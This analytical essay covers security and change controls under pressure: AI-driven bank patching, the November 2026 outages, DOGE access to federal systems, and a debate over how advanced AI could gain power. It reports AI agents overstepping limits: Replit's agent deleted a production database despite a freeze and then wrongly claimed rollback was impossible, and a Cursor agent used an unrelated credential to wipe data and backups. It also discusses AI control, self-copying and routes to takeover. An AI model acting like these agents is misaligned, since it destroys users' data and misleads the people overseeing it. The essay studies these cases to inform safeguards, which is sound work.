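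Stronger security makes a target safer against attackers who make a similar effort, but an attacker who has chosen that target may work harder. The people behind Stuxnet wanted one site, prepared for years and got their program in. A well-protected bank also depends on its suppliers' security. Suppose twenty suppliers can send it updates, and an attacker has an independent 6 per cent chance of getting hostile code into each one's product. He then has about a 71 per cent chance of reaching the bank through at least one of them. The bank can't run its suppliers' security, but it can decide what each supplier's program may read, change and connect to once installed.

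## Do institutions keep their controls when under pressure?

A bank can change how much a supplier's program is allowed to do on its systems. Most of the delay to the fee rule came from habit, so managers can shorten it without breaking any law. In 2025 and 2026, institutions had strong reasons to loosen their access and change controls. AI was exposing security flaws faster than staff could fix them, a new American administration wanted its own people to have access to government systems, and companies hoped to save money by letting AI agents work unsupervised.

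### Large US banks patch in days

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A month later, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the model was finding hundreds to thousands of low- to moderate-severity flaws. In some cases, banks were patching flaws within days that they might previously have left for weeks.

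Banks had reason to put off fixing such flaws, because each does little harm on its own. Mythos was good at combining them. Suppose one flaw reveals the names of staff accounts, a second allows unlimited guesses at a password, and a third lets any account read payment files. Together they let a stranger read the files. Fixing any one would stop this attack, but a bank with a thousand flaws can't tell which combinations an attacker will find.

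After warnings from regulators and policymakers, the banks' managers relaxed one control by cutting the time for testing and scheduling patches. Reuters does not report that any bank let one person write, approve and deploy a patch alone. The banks didn't need anyone's permission to patch faster, because the deadlines in the rules are upper limits. The card industry standard, for example, allows up to a month for critical patches.

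A hypothetical example shows when it makes sense to rush a patch. Suppose the patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage after two weeks of testing and a 3 per cent chance after two days, and that an intrusion costs ten times as much as an outage. The shorter test saves twelve days of exposure, so it is worth the risk if the chance of an intrusion through the flaw being patched is above 1 in 6,000 a day, or about 6 per cent a year.

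A bank that hurries a hundred such patches should expect three outages instead of one. The increase would not prove that its managers were wrong to hurry any of the patches.

For most flaws, however, the chance of an attack seems to be lower than that. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026), a Reuters report from November, quotes Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck as saying that about 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or one in 73. The chance of an attacker using a particular flaw against a particular bank is even lower.

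On those figures, a bank should hurry patches only for the flaws it has specific reason to worry about. But the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and some of the flaws had been public for only a few weeks. It also reflects what attackers could do before tools like Mythos were widely available. If AI makes it easy to turn any flaw into an attack, past figures will understate the danger.

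Smaller banks faced the same choice with less information. According to Reuters, they could not afford the model or lacked the computing capacity to use it, so they relied on findings that the largest banks shared with them.

### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

In November 2026 Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 software flaws, nearly twenty times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys cited by Khaleej Times. Microsoft usually bundles many fixes into one update, so customers did not have to approve 1,200 separate changes, but an update with more fixes has more ways to fail.

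Three large outages then happened within five days. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed on Thursday 12 November, American air traffic stopped on Friday, and JPMorgan's banking services failed on Monday. Experts told Reuters that hurried patching probably caused the outages. Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of a company that sells automated attack testing, said that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure, which everything else depends on, within hours and often without full testing.

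His explanation is plausible, though his company benefits from concern about security. British financial firms' emergency changes failed slightly less often than their other changes in 2019, but those firms were dealing with far fewer flaws. His explanation also doesn't establish what caused any particular outage, and the three outages had different causes.

The air traffic stoppage had nothing to do with a security patch: it followed a contractor's installation of a router in Arkansas.

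Microsoft's outage came from software changes. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* attributes it to a technical issue during an upgrade. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in an interview on 22 November that updates had interacted with each other (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Testing each update separately can miss such a fault. Smith said the company had made nine fixes and planned thirteen more.

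The evidence on JPMorgan is weaker. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, quote the bank's spokesman, who said the delays came from a software bug in a hardware system on the bank's premises, not a cyberattack. Customers of other banks had delays only when sending money to Chase customers or receiving it from them.

An FBI official traced the disruption to a software release that JPMorgan had rolled out to some of its systems earlier that Monday, according to Outlook India, citing Fox Business. The official did not say whether the release contained a security patch, a new feature or both.

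Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in an interview on 22 November, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He blamed patches for the previous week's trouble and named JPMorgan, but gave no evidence. He may have had information from the bank, since Treasury officials had been making inquiries.

Nobody has publicly shown that a security patch caused JPMorgan's outage. The timing doesn't help establish the cause, because any outage in the second half of a month comes soon after Microsoft's main updates, which come out on the second Tuesday of each month.

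The bank's change ticket would probably settle the matter, because it should show whether the release was an emergency change, what it was for and how long it had been tested. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, planned to examine the incident in depth, according to an unnamed source cited by Khaleej Times. The OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, had already called the outage isolated.

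If the OCC finds that shortened testing was to blame, it could press banks to test for longer, but the delay would leave flaws unpatched. Smith expects the risk of such disruption to last for months. IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026) reports that he called for better ways to test and install updates. Such methods, including staged deployment, would let banks keep the shorter deadline with fewer failures.

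### ING prefers to lose a few hours

Pressure from attackers has also led ING to tighten its controls. Its technology chief, Daniele Tonella, told Bloomberg TV in December 2026 that the bank was separating its systems more strictly to make attacks costlier, even though customers may wait longer for new features. PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) also quotes him as saying that ING shuts systems down "at the first smell of something not being exactly right". He said the bank always considers an intrusion a greater risk than losing a service for a few hours.

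ING therefore accepts slower delivery and less reliable service for the sake of security. How much harm this does depends on how many alarms are false. If a bank switches off its payments system for three hours once a month, customers lose 36 hours of service a year, or 0.4 per cent of the time. That might be acceptable for a savings account but not for a card system at Christmas.

Whoever can switch off a bank's systems also holds a powerful credential. An attacker who can't get into the ledger could try to set off enough alarms that the bank shuts it down, much as Colonial Pipeline shut down its own pipeline. A bank with ING's policy must also be able to restart quickly, which takes practice.

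Tonella described a policy, and he did not publish how often ING has used it or how much later its features arrive.

### DOGE at the US Treasury

Security staff can argue with managers about a patch, but they will find it harder to refuse an order from the head of their government department.

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House organisation that placed small teams in federal agencies. One team wanted access to the systems of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments, more than a billion of them a year. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, reportedly resisted and left at the end of January. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent approved the access.

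The best account of what followed is a sworn statement from February 2025 by Joseph Gioeli, a senior official at the bureau. From 28 January Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer on the team, had a bureau laptop and copies of the source code of several payment systems. He could edit these copies but could not put the edited code into production. In early February the bureau also gave him access to live payment databases, which was supposed to be read-only.

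On 5 February staff mistakenly gave Elez permission to change data in a database of the Secure Payment System, through which agencies certify payments. They noticed the error the next morning and corrected it. Gioeli said Elez had used the system only in a supervised session and probably never knew that he could change the data. He also said the initial investigation indicated that Elez had changed nothing. Elez resigned on 6 February because of racist posts on social media.

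Elez could change copies of the payment code and, for about a day, the data in one live system. He could not have deployed new payment software on his own, because the barrier between the copies and production held. Early press reports that he could rewrite the code were therefore partly right, as was the Treasury's statement that his access was read-only.

The bureau had also put software on his laptop to stop data from leaving, but later found that he had emailed a spreadsheet with names and payment details to two officials at another agency, without encrypting it or getting the required approval.

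Government policy changed payments more than any code Elez wrote. According to court papers, staff began picking out certain foreign-aid payments so the State Department could review them before the money went out. DOGE also announced in February that the Treasury had begun requiring a code linking each payment to a budget account. Auditors might well welcome this rule, and the bureau could have introduced it without giving outsiders access to its databases.

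The usual vetting and training lapsed, and a senior official lost the freedom to refuse. Separation of duties requires someone who can say no. If one superior can remove everyone who does, the bureau still has an approval step, but the approver is no longer independent.

States and labour unions then asked courts to intervene, both here and at the Social Security Administration.

| Date in 2025 | System | Court decision |
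|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Treasury payments | A New York judge temporarily bars political appointees and outside staff |
| 21 February | Treasury payments | A second New York judge bars the DOGE team from systems that hold personal data |
| 7 March | Treasury payments | A Washington judge declines to block access in a separate lawsuit |
| 20 March | Social Security records | A Maryland judge temporarily blocks access to data that identifies people |
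| 11 April | Treasury payments | The New York judge admits one team member after training and vetting |
| 17 April | Social Security records | The Maryland judge extends the block for the length of the case |
| 27 May | Treasury payments | The New York judge admits four more, and later staff on the same conditions |
| 6 June | Social Security records | The Supreme Court lifts the block while the appeal continues |

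In the New York case, Judge Jeannette Vargas found that the Treasury had rushed the process without good reason and had not properly considered the risks. She did not rule that political appointees could never see the payment systems. By the end of May the team had access again, but only for members who had completed the training and checks that the Treasury had skipped in January, so the court had in effect restored the Treasury's own procedure.

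### Social Security: approval by the people who asked

The Social Security Administration keeps a database with the name, birth date and parents' names of everyone who has ever received a Social Security number. The agency's acting head, Michelle King, left in February 2025 after reportedly refusing to give a DOGE team access to such records. Her replacement, Leland Dudek, gave the team access.

Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland found that the agency had not explained why people looking for fraud needed to see the identifiable records of almost everyone in the country. Her order applied the principle of least privilege by letting trained and vetted staff use anonymised data, and see personal details only if they gave a specific written reason. The Supreme Court suspended her order by six votes to three, in a short ruling that let the team see the records to do its work.

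In April 2025 the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that the agency had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its list of dead people, after a DOGE engineer sent it an initial batch of names. Banks and employers use that list, so someone on it may lose a bank account or a job. The White House said the people had links to terrorism or crime. The Post reported that a senior executive who objected was removed from his office.

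The database accepted the entries because the staff who made them were entitled to do so, not because of a flaw in the software. The bank's production server would accept a €3,000 fee for the same reason. If the program had required a death certificate for each entry, someone would have had to change the program first, which would at least have taken longer and left another record.

In August 2025 the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied the whole database to a cloud system without the usual independent security oversight. According to the complaint, the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, had authorised the system in July, writing that the business need outweighed the security risk and that he accepted all the risks. The agency replied that the data was in a secure environment cut off from the internet and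 that it knew of no breach.

Federal rules require a senior official to accept the risk of a new system, and on this account Moghaddassi did. But he had come to the agency as part of DOGE, whose staff wanted the copy. An authorisation by someone from the same group provides little of the independent scrutiny the rule is meant to ensure.

The courts had also been working from inaccurate statements about what the team had done, which the Justice Department corrected in January 2026. It told the Maryland court that team members had shared data in March 2025 through Cloudflare, an outside internet service the agency had not approved for this purpose. One member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency said it had seen no evidence that data reached the group.

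If the agency had kept a record of every file that left its network, it could have discovered this without relying on what staff told it. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that the agency's inspector general was investigating a complaint that a former team member had claimed he took copies of two databases with him. He denied wrongdoing.

The Supreme Court's interim order settled who could see the records during the case, not whether the access was legal. A later ruling against the government could close the accounts and order staff to delete copies, but it could not reverse the disclosure the way an organisation can reverse a faulty fee. People would still know what they had read, and nobody could easily prove that no copy remained.

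By November 2025, DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation, according to the head of the government's personnel office, but some of its members had taken permanent posts in agencies. Their access now depends on those posts, which makes it more ordinary and less visible.

### AI agents with production credentials

Companies give AI agents access to production because an agent that has to ask permission before every step saves less time. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the agents discussed here had credentials for the systems they damaged or could easily find them.

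In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service that builds programs from written descriptions. He had told its agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible.

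Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the database enforced it. The agent's credential was valid. A credential without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion, whereas a more obedient model would only have made it less likely.

PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, had a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that an agent using Anthropic's Claude in the coding tool Cursor had a credential problem during a routine job. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production data at Railway, its hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups.

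Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses and said he did not know it could also delete data. Nobody can review and stop a command in nine seconds, so only a limit on the credential or a delay built into the deletion could have helped. Railway later recovered the data.

The evidence about Amazon is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that the agent had decided to delete and recreate a working environment. The interruption affected a tool that customers use to check their costs, in one region of mainland China.

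Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". An engineer had broader permissions than intended, and Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

Both accounts may be true. The permissions made the deletion possible and, if the employees are right, the agent chose it. Whether AI increased the risk depends on how often agents delete a working environment to fix a minor fault, compared with human engineers who have the same permissions. If engineers do so once in 10,000 repairs and agents once in 1,000, agents make such accidents ten times as likely, even though better permissions would have prevented all of them. Amazon has not published such figures.

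A second dispute followed in March, after Amazon's shopping website failed for several hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it was reviewing had involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

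Business Insider, which saw internal documents, reported that the largest outage followed a change someone deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval procedure. If so, the outage is a better example of skipped change control than of bad AI code. An employee who could deploy without approval in March could have done so before the company had any AI tools.

### How often do agents act without approval?

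No representative survey seems to measure how often companies let agents deploy to production without a person's approval. The closest figures cover agents' actions in general.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of its own products, found that new users of its coding tool, Claude Code, had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share was over 40 per cent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They had evidently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which can work when a mistake takes minutes but is too slow when it takes nine seconds.

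Anthropic sampled actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 73 per cent had some human involvement and 0.8 per cent were irreversible. A Claude model made these judgements from limited information, which did not cover every safeguard that customers had in place. Most of the actions probably did not involve a production system.

Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, surveyed more than 900 executives for a report it published in January 2026. The executives said people verify 69 per cent of the decisions their agents make. That figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, and "verify" may mean anything from reading the code to glancing at a summary.

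If these shares are roughly right, companies could keep approval for irreversible actions, where it matters most, without using much staff time. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes five minutes. Approving everything would take almost seventeen hours, more than a full working day for two people. If only 0.8 per cent of the actions are irreversible, approving just those would mean one or two approvals a day, which would take about eight minutes on average.

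The company must first identify those actions correctly. Replit's agent wrongly claimed that a reversible deletion was permanent, and Crane did not know that his credential allowed deletions at all. It is therefore safer for the database to hold every deletion for approval than for the agent to decide which ones need it. Some harmful changes also look reversible. A wrong interest rate can be corrected in seconds, but customers may already have taken out loans based on it.

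### Which controls came back?

Replit announced the quickest fix. Within days, Masad said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a program would no longer touch live data. Banks have separated the two for decades, but Replit had grown without doing so because the separation made building a program slower and more complicated for beginners. Replit was also adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

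Railway changed the command that had deleted PocketOS's data so that it now delays deletion. The change protects all Railway customers, whether or not they have heard of the incident, and causes them almost no inconvenience unless they want data deleted immediately.

After the December interruption, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production, though it still maintained that AI was not the cause. Business Insider reported that after the March outages, Amazon started a 90-day programme for about 335 of its most important systems, under which two people had to review each change and engineers had to use the formal approval procedure. Amazon disputed reports that it now required senior engineers to approve all AI-assisted changes by junior staff.

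A 90-day rule can easily lapse. If outages fall, managers may decide that the extra review worked or that they no longer need it. To find out whether it is still preventing failures, Amazon could keep two reviewers for a random half of the 335 systems and compare failures in the two halves.

These companies repaired their controls partly because failures lost them customers or sales, a pressure that government agencies don't face in the same way. At the Treasury, a judge ordered the repair, which took about three months. At Social Security, a judge ordered something similar, but a higher court suspended the order, and much of what the public later learned came from a whistleblower and from the government's own correction.

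Large banks have less reason to go back to slower patching. One of Reuters' sources said that constant testing with tools like Mythos was the new normal. As long as such tools keep finding flaws, a bank that again waits weeks to patch takes a risk that its competitors do not. Banks may make up for the lost testing time with more automation, as Smith suggests, or with stricter separation, as at ING.

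The cases also differ in which controls held. Elez could not deploy code, whatever his superiors wanted that week, because the systems did not allow it. Bessent could have ordered the bureau to give him production access, but someone would have had to set it up and leave a record. Lemkin's instruction depended on the agent choosing to follow it, and the Treasury's usual practice of careful vetting depended on whoever was in charge doing the same.

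This sample is small and skewed because reporters cover outages, lawsuits and leaks. A bank manager who refused to shorten a test in May 2026, with no incident afterwards, would not have made the news. Regulators could get better evidence by asking banks each year how many changes skipped a normal step, who allowed it, how many failed, and how long the exception lasted. The FCA collected some of this data for 2019. Collecting it again for 2026 would show whether banks restored the testing time they gave up after Mythos.

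## What do these limits imply for the power of advanced AI?

The Treasury's systems kept Marko Elez from deploying code even after his superiors had given him access. Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI will change the world slowly depends on such barriers. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that software gets much of it from people who grant access. A system could therefore become far more capable without becoming much more powerful.

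### The case for slow change

The argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay can be laid out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The invention of AI methods, their application in products and their diffusion through society happen at different speeds, and AI has most of its effects, good and bad, through diffusion.
2. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are costly, because organisations test carefully and regulators make them do so.
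3. Power takes access as well as capability, and organisations let a system near important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones.
4. These limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.
5. Therefore even very capable AI will transform the economy over decades, and people will stay in control of it.

Their evidence for slow diffusion comes partly from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still use decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed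 antibiotics, which is no use in a tool meant to warn the doctor first.

They also compare AI with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had little effect on measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking its work. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their analysis excludes military AI.

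They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, because one failure or leak could then do great harm. To control AI at work, they favour audits, monitoring, least privilege, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse. They do not want a human to approve every action, because the approver would start agreeing without checking, or a less careful competitor would win.

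*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, explains that its argument for seeing AI as normal technology does not depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

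They also conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Premise 4 implies that self-improvement would make little difference, so they evidently hold that premise with less confidence than the others.

### Cautious hospitals and hasty doctors

The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects fast change, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Its members expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of 2025.

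The project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using a chatbot immediately. The project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Companies can be hasty too. In July 2025 Elon Musk's social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew Grok, and millions of people continued to use it afterwards.

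Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix risky uses with harmless ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The two sets of figures differ too much to describe the same behaviour, and the surveys probably used different questions. A doctor who once asked a chatbot about a drug might be counted in the first set but not the second.

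Even the higher figure does not show that hospitals gave AI any access. When a doctor types a treatment plan into a chatbot, the chatbot cannot write the prescription. The doctor writes it with her own credential and can ignore the chatbot's advice. But if she usually follows that advice, the chatbot influences treatment without the hospital's approval.

Such influence can be large even if people use AI rarely. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that, according to the AI Futures Project, matched the answers four popular AI models gave when people asked them how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied having used AI but would not say who had done the calculation, and nobody has established what happened. If a staff member did get the formula from a chatbot, a few minutes of AI use affected trade with most of the world. Those minutes would barely change Narayanan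 and Kapoor's measure of adoption, which is the share of working hours in which people use AI (between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent in August 2024).

### Human approval on paper

*AI is not normal technology* argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is little evidence about the technology they are adopting. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the next ten years, that would not show that AI will resemble electricity in the end, because AI may do the thinking itself, while past technologies gave people better tools to think with.

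Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that AI will leave people behind in this way, because people can use AI as well. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than a person using it. The critique objects that this claim is true by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the person using it. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone, but according to the critique, the human had stopped being useful by about 2013.

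Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation. But according to the critique, AI predicts protein shapes with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 40 per cent for humans, and speed alone does not explain AI's success.

The same thing could happen to approval at a bank, where the product owner for payments must approve the fee rule. If an AI system judges such changes better than he does, every objection he raises makes the bank slightly worse off, and his managers will notice. He might keep his credential and continue to sign off on changes, but stop disagreeing. The bank would still comply with its procedures, but the AI system would in effect make the decisions.

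Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put a similar case to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate published in April 2025. She described companies whose human chief executives let AI make all the decisions because every competitor does so. Narayanan answered that "we're definitely headed for that world". He was not sure it would be dangerous and compared it to the way companies came to depend on the internet. He expected the change to take decades, with jobs shifting towards whatever AI still does badly.

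In his answer, he concedes that competition can transfer power to AI without anyone breaking a rule. How fast this can happen is still disputed. The banks that cut their testing time within weeks of getting Mythos show that institutions can move fast when they feel threatened, though these banks gave up only testing time and still made the decision themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can keep competition from eroding safety, because it penalises careless companies for the harm they do. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most careful of four companies, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They admit that social media did not follow this pattern, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation program caused a particular harm. Some of a bank's errors are also harder to trace than others. Customers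 notice a wrong fee within a day, but if an AI system gradually lends to the wrong businesses, the losses may appear years later and have several possible causes.

### Can AI remove the delays itself?

The AI Futures Project also expects AI to help overcome the obstacles to its own adoption. Very capable systems could give "intellectual and bureaucratic assistance" and persuade governments to cut red tape. If so, premise 4 is wrong, because an AI system can help overcome a limit that lies outside it.

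Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between the two sides in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. He expects them to hold AI back heavily at first. He thinks AI will eventually find ways around most of them, for example by improving clinical trials, but never around the laws of physics. Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in a hopeful account, but he accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the early years.

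People imposed most of the delay to the bank's fee rule. AI could read the code, fill in the ticket, and use the bank's own records to show managers that nightly deployment would be safe. Other delays come from the outside world. Suppose a fault affects one transfer in 10,000, and the bank first sends 500 transfers a day through the new version. The fault will take 20 days on average to appear, no matter how good the monitoring software is. AI can shorten this wait by generating realistic test payments, if it has information about what real ones look like.

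An AI that could talk people into anything could talk a credential holder into approving a harmful change, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is relevant to these limits. They note that the experiments they had seen required little of participants, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity. *AI is not normal technology* says their predictions about persuasion and forecasting are already false or soon will be.

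But AI does not need unusual powers of persuasion to remove delays. Abolishing a weekly meeting that never rejects anything is not against a manager's interests, so he may only need to see the figures. Approval could therefore become much faster even if the prediction about persuasion is correct. Limits on AI's persuasive power would protect controls only where the people who run them would lose by giving them up.

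### Software that asks nobody

Premise 3 describes how organisations grant access, so it does not apply to software that takes access without permission, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much this matters. Narayanan mostly asks how long it will take before AI does most jobs, which depends on the slowest adopters, while Cotra asks when the first disastrous use will happen, which depends on the fastest. Criminals and runaway systems do not wait for regulatory approval, and they need to succeed in only one place.

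The AI Futures Project compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which protects an email account against a spammer but not against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Mossad has other ways of getting what it wants. The project accepts that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is close to human ability, and its own scenario includes such controls. It doubts that they will stop a much more capable AI, and would rather make sure that such an AI does not want to get past them.

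Narayanan thinks everyone should assume that any model can copy itself to other computers, and should build defences that do not depend on preventing this. If weak models cause small incidents first, defenders can learn from those incidents before stronger models arrive. He also expects AI to help defenders, who can use it to search their own systems for flaws before attackers do.

Cotra replies that defenders may not be able to trust their own AI. If many powerful systems have aims their makers did not intend, those guarding a network might cooperate with those attacking it. Narayanan's plan also requires small incidents to come before large ones. The incidents of 2026 fit his expectation so far, since the agents did limited harm and the organisations tightened their defences. But they also show that a warning may arrive late, as Australia's government found after the Medicare breach.

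### Three ways around established institutions

Even if established institutions adopt AI slowly, concluding that capable software will gain little power requires assuming that it can gain power only through those institutions' systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not state this assumption, and software could lawfully gain power in at least three other ways.

**New organisations.** A company founded this year has no COBOL ledger or change advisory board, so it can write its procedures around AI from the start. Narayanan doubts that AI would give such a company a lasting advantage, because its competitors can use the same AI. But established competitors also have to fit the AI into systems that are forty years old.

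A new bank still has to deal with established institutions almost at once, because it needs a licence and access to the payment networks. In the European Union, Article 17 applies to new and old banks alike. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority may first license a new bank with restrictions, typically a £50,000 cap on its total deposits, for up to a year while the bank finishes preparing.

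The British bank Monzo grew quickly by this route. It built its own banking software and went from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022, but its checks on customers did not keep up. In August 2020 the regulator, the FCA, barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo still signed up more than 34,000 of them, and the FCA fined it £21.1 million in July 2025. The FCA limited Monzo's growth only after years of failings, and the fine was small for a bank of its size.

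Even fast-growing companies take years to displace older ones. A newcomer with 1 per cent of a market needs almost twelve years to reach half of it if its share grows by 40 per cent a year, and between five and six years if its share doubles every year. Both are slow by the standards of AI research but faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who assume that advanced AI will dissolve human institutions. Monzo's history supports this criticism, since the bank grew by joining the existing system of licences and payments. Narayanan and Kapoor advise developers not to build large "AI organizations" that run alongside ordinary ones, because these would give AI the autonomy and resources that make it powerful.

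**Services that people adopt directly.** Suppose ten million people each let the same AI assistant pay €2,000 of bills a month. The assistant then directs €20 billion a month, though no bank has installed it or put it through change control. Banks see each payment as an ordinary instruction from a customer.

Banks can also limit the assistant when it asks for a payment, by requiring the customer to confirm it, capping the amount or holding anything unusual. In the European Union, a company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts also needs permission from a financial regulator. If it has that permission and the customer agrees, the bank generally has to cooperate. Customers therefore decide which authorised companies get access, and the bank can restrict only individual payments.

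These limits apply to each account separately. If a faulty update makes the assistant pay every electricity bill twice, each payment may be small enough to stay within the limit, even though the total runs into hundreds of millions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar risk in their example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They think the underlying problem is that one company has so much control, and they want more competition.

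**Work inside AI companies.** The AI Futures Project puts most weight on this route. AI companies know how to use their own products, and the project sees no particular reason why they couldn't adopt the latest models quickly. Article 17 does not cover the companies' research computers. According to *AI is not normal technology*, Claude Code had already written about 90 per cent of its own code.

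AI could speed up research far more than software delivery at a bank if it can do a larger share of the research work. Suppose a company's research team spends 80 per cent of its time on work that AI could do instantly, and the other 20 per cent waiting for experiments to run. AI would then make the research five times faster. These percentages are invented, and the real limit depends on how many experiments the company's computers can run at once.

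Cotra fears that companies will use AI mainly to improve AI, and sell just enough of it to keep their investors. The outside world would see little change for years and then suddenly face a far more capable system. Narayanan considers this unlikely because he thinks AI has to learn many skills by working in real organisations. An AI system cannot learn from a simulation what a particular bank never wrote down, such as why its 1987 interest program drops fractions of a cent.

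An AI company also depends on others for money, chips and electricity. A grid operator can take years to connect a new data centre, and investors can refuse to fund it. When the company sells its product to a bank, the bank's change control applies. These limits don't help if the product is already capable enough to get into systems without permission, so both sides care about what happens inside AI companies before a product goes on sale.

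All three routes eventually involve a licensing authority, a bank or a grid operator, which usually examines the company rather than its code. A bank's reviewers look at every change to its payments system, but a regulator that has licensed a company may not look at its software again for months, while the company deploys new versions every day. Software that takes one of these routes therefore goes through fewer checks, but failing one can shut down the whole business.

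### What each side expects to see

When members of the AI Futures Project asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. An uneventful 2027 would not refute the other side, whose view allows for self-improvement to begin as late as 2035. Settling the dispute will therefore require earlier and more specific signs, and Narayanan named several that would change his mind.

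| Observation | Narayanan and Kapoor expect | Their critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns messy real-world work mainly from games and simulations | Rarely, because it has to learn on the job | Increasingly often |
| A general assistant handles email and bookings reliably without special preparation | Only after separate progress on reliability, security and cost | Soon after AI learns to notice its own mistakes |
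| AI inside AI companies leads teams and spends large sums | A gradual increase | A rapid increase, before similar changes elsewhere |
| Attackers gain more from better AI than defenders do | No, if defenders use AI too | Possible, especially if defenders cannot trust their AI |
| AI takes consequential decisions in medicine, law or government | Slowly, after long testing | Quickly, through individual users and hasty organisations |

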